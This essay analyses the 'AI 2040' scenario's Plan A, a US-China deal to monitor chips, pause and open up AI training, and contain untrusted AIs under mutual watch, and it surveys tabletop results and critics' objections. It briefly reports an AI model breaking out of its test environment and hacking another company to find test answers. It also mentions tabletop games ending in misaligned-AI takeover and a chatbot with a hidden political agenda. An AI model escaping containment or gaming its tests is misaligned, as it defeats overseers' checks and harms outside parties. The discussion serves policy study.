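Planned Obsolescence describes Plan A as, at its simplest, an arms control deal. The two governments begin with the chips. Only a few companies can design or make advanced chips, so the governments send inspectors to their factories and order them to sell only to licensed customers. Most existing chips are in enormous data centres that are hard to hide, and the governments can trace many of the others through customer records. According to Alexander, the team estimates that the governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. AI development stops for about six months in 2029 while engineers set up the monitoring.

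Existing data centres can then keep running models for customers, but engineers limit the connections between their chips so that training a new model there would be extremely inefficient. Customers' conversations stay as private as they are today. Training moves to new data centres, where inspectors from several countries make sure companies publish everything they do.

Kokotajlo told Lawfare that this openness would let scientists anywhere study why a model misbehaved and look for hidden agendas, such as a chatbot with 100 million users quietly favouring its maker's preferred candidate. He said it would also let rival companies copy the leaders' methods. In the story, dozens of them around the world catch up, so nobody has a monopoly.

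The deal might still collapse, and by then the world could have 10 or 100 times as much computing power as in 2029. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times the computing power makes AI research about three times faster, so a hundredfold increase would make it about nine times faster (3²). A new race would then be far quicker than the one the deal had stopped. AI 2040 therefore proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each government would get a kill switch for the data centres the other has built since the deal. If the governments don't trust the switches, the United States could build its data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada. Each could easily seize the other's if the deal collapsed, so the owners would wreck them first. Kokotajlo hopes this would be less likely to start a world war than missile strikes.

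In the early 2030s both countries let companies train more capable models, raising the permitted level together. They stop again in the mid-2030s, when AIs match top human experts. Those AIs don't have to be trustworthy, because they work in data centres they can't escape from, and AIs from other companies and countries watch them. Huge numbers of them work on alignment. Around 2040, once people are confident that alignment is solved, they hand AIs a few ultimate powers, such as the power to refuse a nuclear launch, and superintelligence follows.

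Ordinary people would hardly experience this as a slowdown. Economic growth reaches about 85% a year by 2032–33, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs. The countries agree to limit growth to one doubling a year, partly to protect the balance of power. In Alexander's example, the American economy grows by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%. If they started equal, the American economy would be about nine times as large after ten years, since (2.5/2)¹⁰ ≈ 9.3.

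AI 2040 proposes a delay of about a decade because the team thinks a longer one would be dangerous too. Alexander points out that New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, expired in 2026, and that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The team calculates that a country that had hidden 1.5% of the chips might build a dangerous AI with them in a little over a decade. Eventually, chips and algorithms would improve so much that a university could train such an AI.

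The year 2040 is therefore a rough estimate of how long the world can safely wait. Alexander writes that superintelligence arrives so soon after the handover "just for narrative flow", and that if the AIs need until 2100 to be sure it is safe, they should have that long. As with *AI 2027*, people who remember only the title will miss this and may conclude that AI safety researchers want superintelligence in 2040.

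### Testing a policy with a story

The AI Futures Project wrote its recommendations as a story because of a method it calls scenario scrutiny, which it had explained in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*. A person who favours a policy tries to write a plausible scenario in which it makes the world better, asking at each point what happens next and whether anyone has a reason to act differently. *AI 2040* says that most AI policy proposals fail this test. It supports this with examples, not a count, so "most" is only the group's impression.

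One of their examples is legal liability, which would make AI companies pay for the harm their models do. They imagine such a law in the world of *AI 2027*, when OpenBrain must decide whether to keep using Agent-4. The law might have prevented some risky releases earlier, but it doesn't help with that decision, because stopping would still give China the lead. The authors accept that someone who worries mainly about criminals misusing AI could reject this scenario or defend liability as one useful measure among several. The example therefore shows only that liability isn't enough if the world resembles *AI 2027*.

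AI 2040 tests Plan A under easier conditions than it tests liability. It judges liability in a world where Americans make bad decisions under pressure, but judges Plan A in one where the American government makes good ones. The authors also knew that the story had to end well, and they could fix each problem by adding something to the plot. They did this at least once. They wanted the two countries to pause before either had a superhuman coder, then realised that much of the technology for checking compliance didn't exist yet, so they went back and added an American crash programme to develop it. Writing the scenario had exposed a real gap, and the group changed its present-day priorities as a result. But the programme succeeds in the story because the story has to end well, and a real programme might fail.

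AI 2040 acknowledges part of this problem. It says that a plausible success story is only a minimum requirement for a policy, and that writing one can make people too confident. It also includes a branch in which regulators approve an AI that turns out to be dangerous. Kokotajlo considers this the most likely way for the plan to fail.

Tabletop exercises are a harder test of the plan because the players can wreck it. The group has run about 100 of them, and about ten began with Plan A. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that these went much better on average than the others, though a few ended badly. In one, the governments limited computing power but didn't make research public. Alignment research made little progress, a new administration removed the limits, and misaligned AIs took over. He thought something like this had happened about twice. In another, the AIs were aligned, but the American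 president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping.

There were only ten games, and the group that wrote the plan ran them itself. Each game began with both countries already wanting a deal, so the results don't show whether the countries would come to want one.

Kokotajlo wants officials to play such games as seriously as armed forces do. He told Lawfare about a Japanese war game before the Battle of Midway in 1942, in which the player commanding the American fleet ambushed the Japanese from the north and crushed them. The planners dismissed the result because they assumed the Americans didn't know they were coming. The Americans did know, and Japan lost the battle. The story is a good argument for war games, but it also shows how easily people committed to a plan can explain away a bad result.

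### Whether the two countries would agree

The authors think Plan A is unlikely, putting the chance of it or something similar at 5–20%. Kokotajlo says any major deal with China seems unlikely. His own estimate for the plan rose from 15% to 18% after an incident in July 2026, when an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to look for the test's answers. He also thinks that even under Plan A, the chance of total catastrophe would be roughly 15%. Together, his figures give about a 15% chance (0.18 × 0.85) that the world adopts the plan and avoids catastrophe.

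Many readers objected to the politics. One commenter on Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post thought it so far-fetched to assume an American government that makes only good decisions that smaller problems hardly mattered. The commenter recalled that only Nixon could have opened relations with China, and doubted that any president in the next few years would have enough support from one party and enough trust from the other. Another reader, commenting on the group's launch post, argued that a government frightened enough to make this deal would take over the AI companies instead.

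The authors explain China's part in the deal better than America's. Alexander argues that China is losing the race, so it would benefit from an enforced tie. Kokotajlo compares the deal to the American-Soviet alliance in the Second World War, when officials worked together constantly while their countries spied on each other. He says inspectors could already make sure that chips were switched off, but idle chips can't serve customers. The group estimates that better inspection equipment would cost a few billion dollars to develop and add 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre. The authors assumed that an American president would choose the plan, and none of this explains why one would.

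The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* welcomes open research but calls Plan A "only half of a deal". It points out that Plan A explains in detail how each country could see and destroy the other's computing power, but gives no procedure for making decisions together. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that each country would regulate its own companies and that governments would argue over individual cases, with a lot of yelling at first. This is probably realistic, but it doesn't answer the essay's objection. If China thought an American training method was dangerous and the United States disagreed, China could complain, make threats or destroy the data centres. Kokotajlo considers a breakdown of the deal the second most likely way for the plan to fail.

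The date is another difficulty. The story puts superintelligence without a deal in 2030, which was Larsen's median. But in July, Kokotajlo's median for full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, before the story's deal begins. By November the whole group expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If they are right, governments that follow the story's timetable will start too late.

Within three weeks of publication, Kokotajlo said he wished the story had shown the United States regulating its own companies first and then asking China to do the same. He thought that China would take such an offer more seriously, and that the United States shouldn't wait for long negotiations when it might have less time than it expected. According to Timewell (2026), the group published tentative proposals for domestic regulation in August, and Kokotajlo testified before a Senate subcommittee on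 30 September.

### What a delay would cost

If AI can cure diseases, slowing it down means some people will die who would otherwise have lived. One of Alexander's readers argued that if governments had stopped AI research ten years ago, biologists wouldn't have AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Another replied that AlphaFold does one narrow job and that nobody needs to slow such programs down. But AlphaFold uses the same basic technology as the models people fear, and a broad halt might well have stopped it too.

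Alexander answers that his slow future is faster than the one most enthusiasts expect. He writes that if the investor Marc Andreessen wants a cure for cancer by 2050, Plan A will provide it by 2035. He thinks the real choice is between a cure in 2035 and a catastrophe a few years earlier.

This works only if AI is about to transform the economy, which Pethokoukis (2026) doubts in *Superintelligence soon*. He writes that even readers who accept the technological argument should find the economic one weak, so he wonders about the policies that depend on it. Alexander concedes that if AI will produce only "a few cool gee-whiz" inventions in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything, but says that in that case none of this matters much. Several readers disagreed because a delay would then hold up useful inventions and protect nobody.

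A reader who doubts that superintelligence is near suggested a sensible compromise, promising to support some international limits if AI pushed annual economic growth above 10%, put more than 20% of workers out of a job, or caused a security threat far worse than any so far. These conditions would make a needless delay less likely, but they wouldn't satisfy the authors, who expect AI companies to automate their own research before most other work. The danger could therefore arrive before it was visible in the economy.

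### What the authors say about the race now

Plan A answers part of the charge that *AI 2027* encouraged a race. Vance had asked whether China would pause too, and the plan proposes in detail how to make sure that it does. Open research would also make winning less valuable, because a company that had to publish its methods couldn't stay far ahead for long.

Readers can reject the plan and still be excited by its forecast. AI 2040 predicts that AI companies will probably build smarter-than-human systems within "1 to 10 years". Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that automating the whole economy would be worth about $40 trillion a year. He was explaining why he expects AGI soon, but a company could use the same figure to raise money. The plan might even encourage some data-centre construction, because its kill switches apply only to centres built after the deal. A country that expected a deal in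 2029 would have a reason to build as many as it could before then.

When Frazier asked him on the Lawfare podcast which criticism had affected him most, Kokotajlo mentioned the one about domestic regulation and then an argument by Richard Ngo, an AI researcher. Ngo thinks the group is unintentionally strengthening a harmful story about a race with China. He would rather deny that it is a race, because a country that loses control of its AIs hasn't won anything. "I do feel like maybe he's right about that," Kokotajlo said. He said the group's members write about the race because policymakers already think in those terms, and they want to start from that view and show policymakers a way out.

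Kokotajlo conceded that the emphasis on China might do harm, which is the closest he or Alexander came in 2026 to accepting the charge. But he didn't say that publishing short timelines had been a mistake. He said that *AI 2027* "blew up bigger than expected" and that he thought it had helped the public discussion. The group wrote another large scenario to build on that success. Alexander didn't mention the charge when he introduced Plan A. He wrote that he had been close to despair for a year or two because an uncontrolled intelligence explosion and a halt to technological progress both seemed terrible. He presented the plan as a "floor", so that people can ask any politician with a different idea whether it would turn out at least as well.

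Kokotajlo also told 80,000 Hours that events were "going roughly as I expected" when he wrote *AI 2027*. He said alignment was going somewhat worse, because nothing in the story's 2026 is as serious as the Hugging Face hack. He said government was doing somewhat better, because the Trump administration had repeatedly fought with Anthropic, whereas the leading company in *AI 2027* wins over the White House.

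He was most encouraged by a petition that about 1,000 employees of AI companies signed after Plan A came out. It said that the government should be able to slow AI development and should coordinate this with other countries. He told Lawfare that OpenAI and Anthropic more or less endorsed it. He didn't claim that either scenario had caused the petition, but AI company employees are the people who hear most often that superintelligence is near, and many of them responded by asking for a way to slow down.
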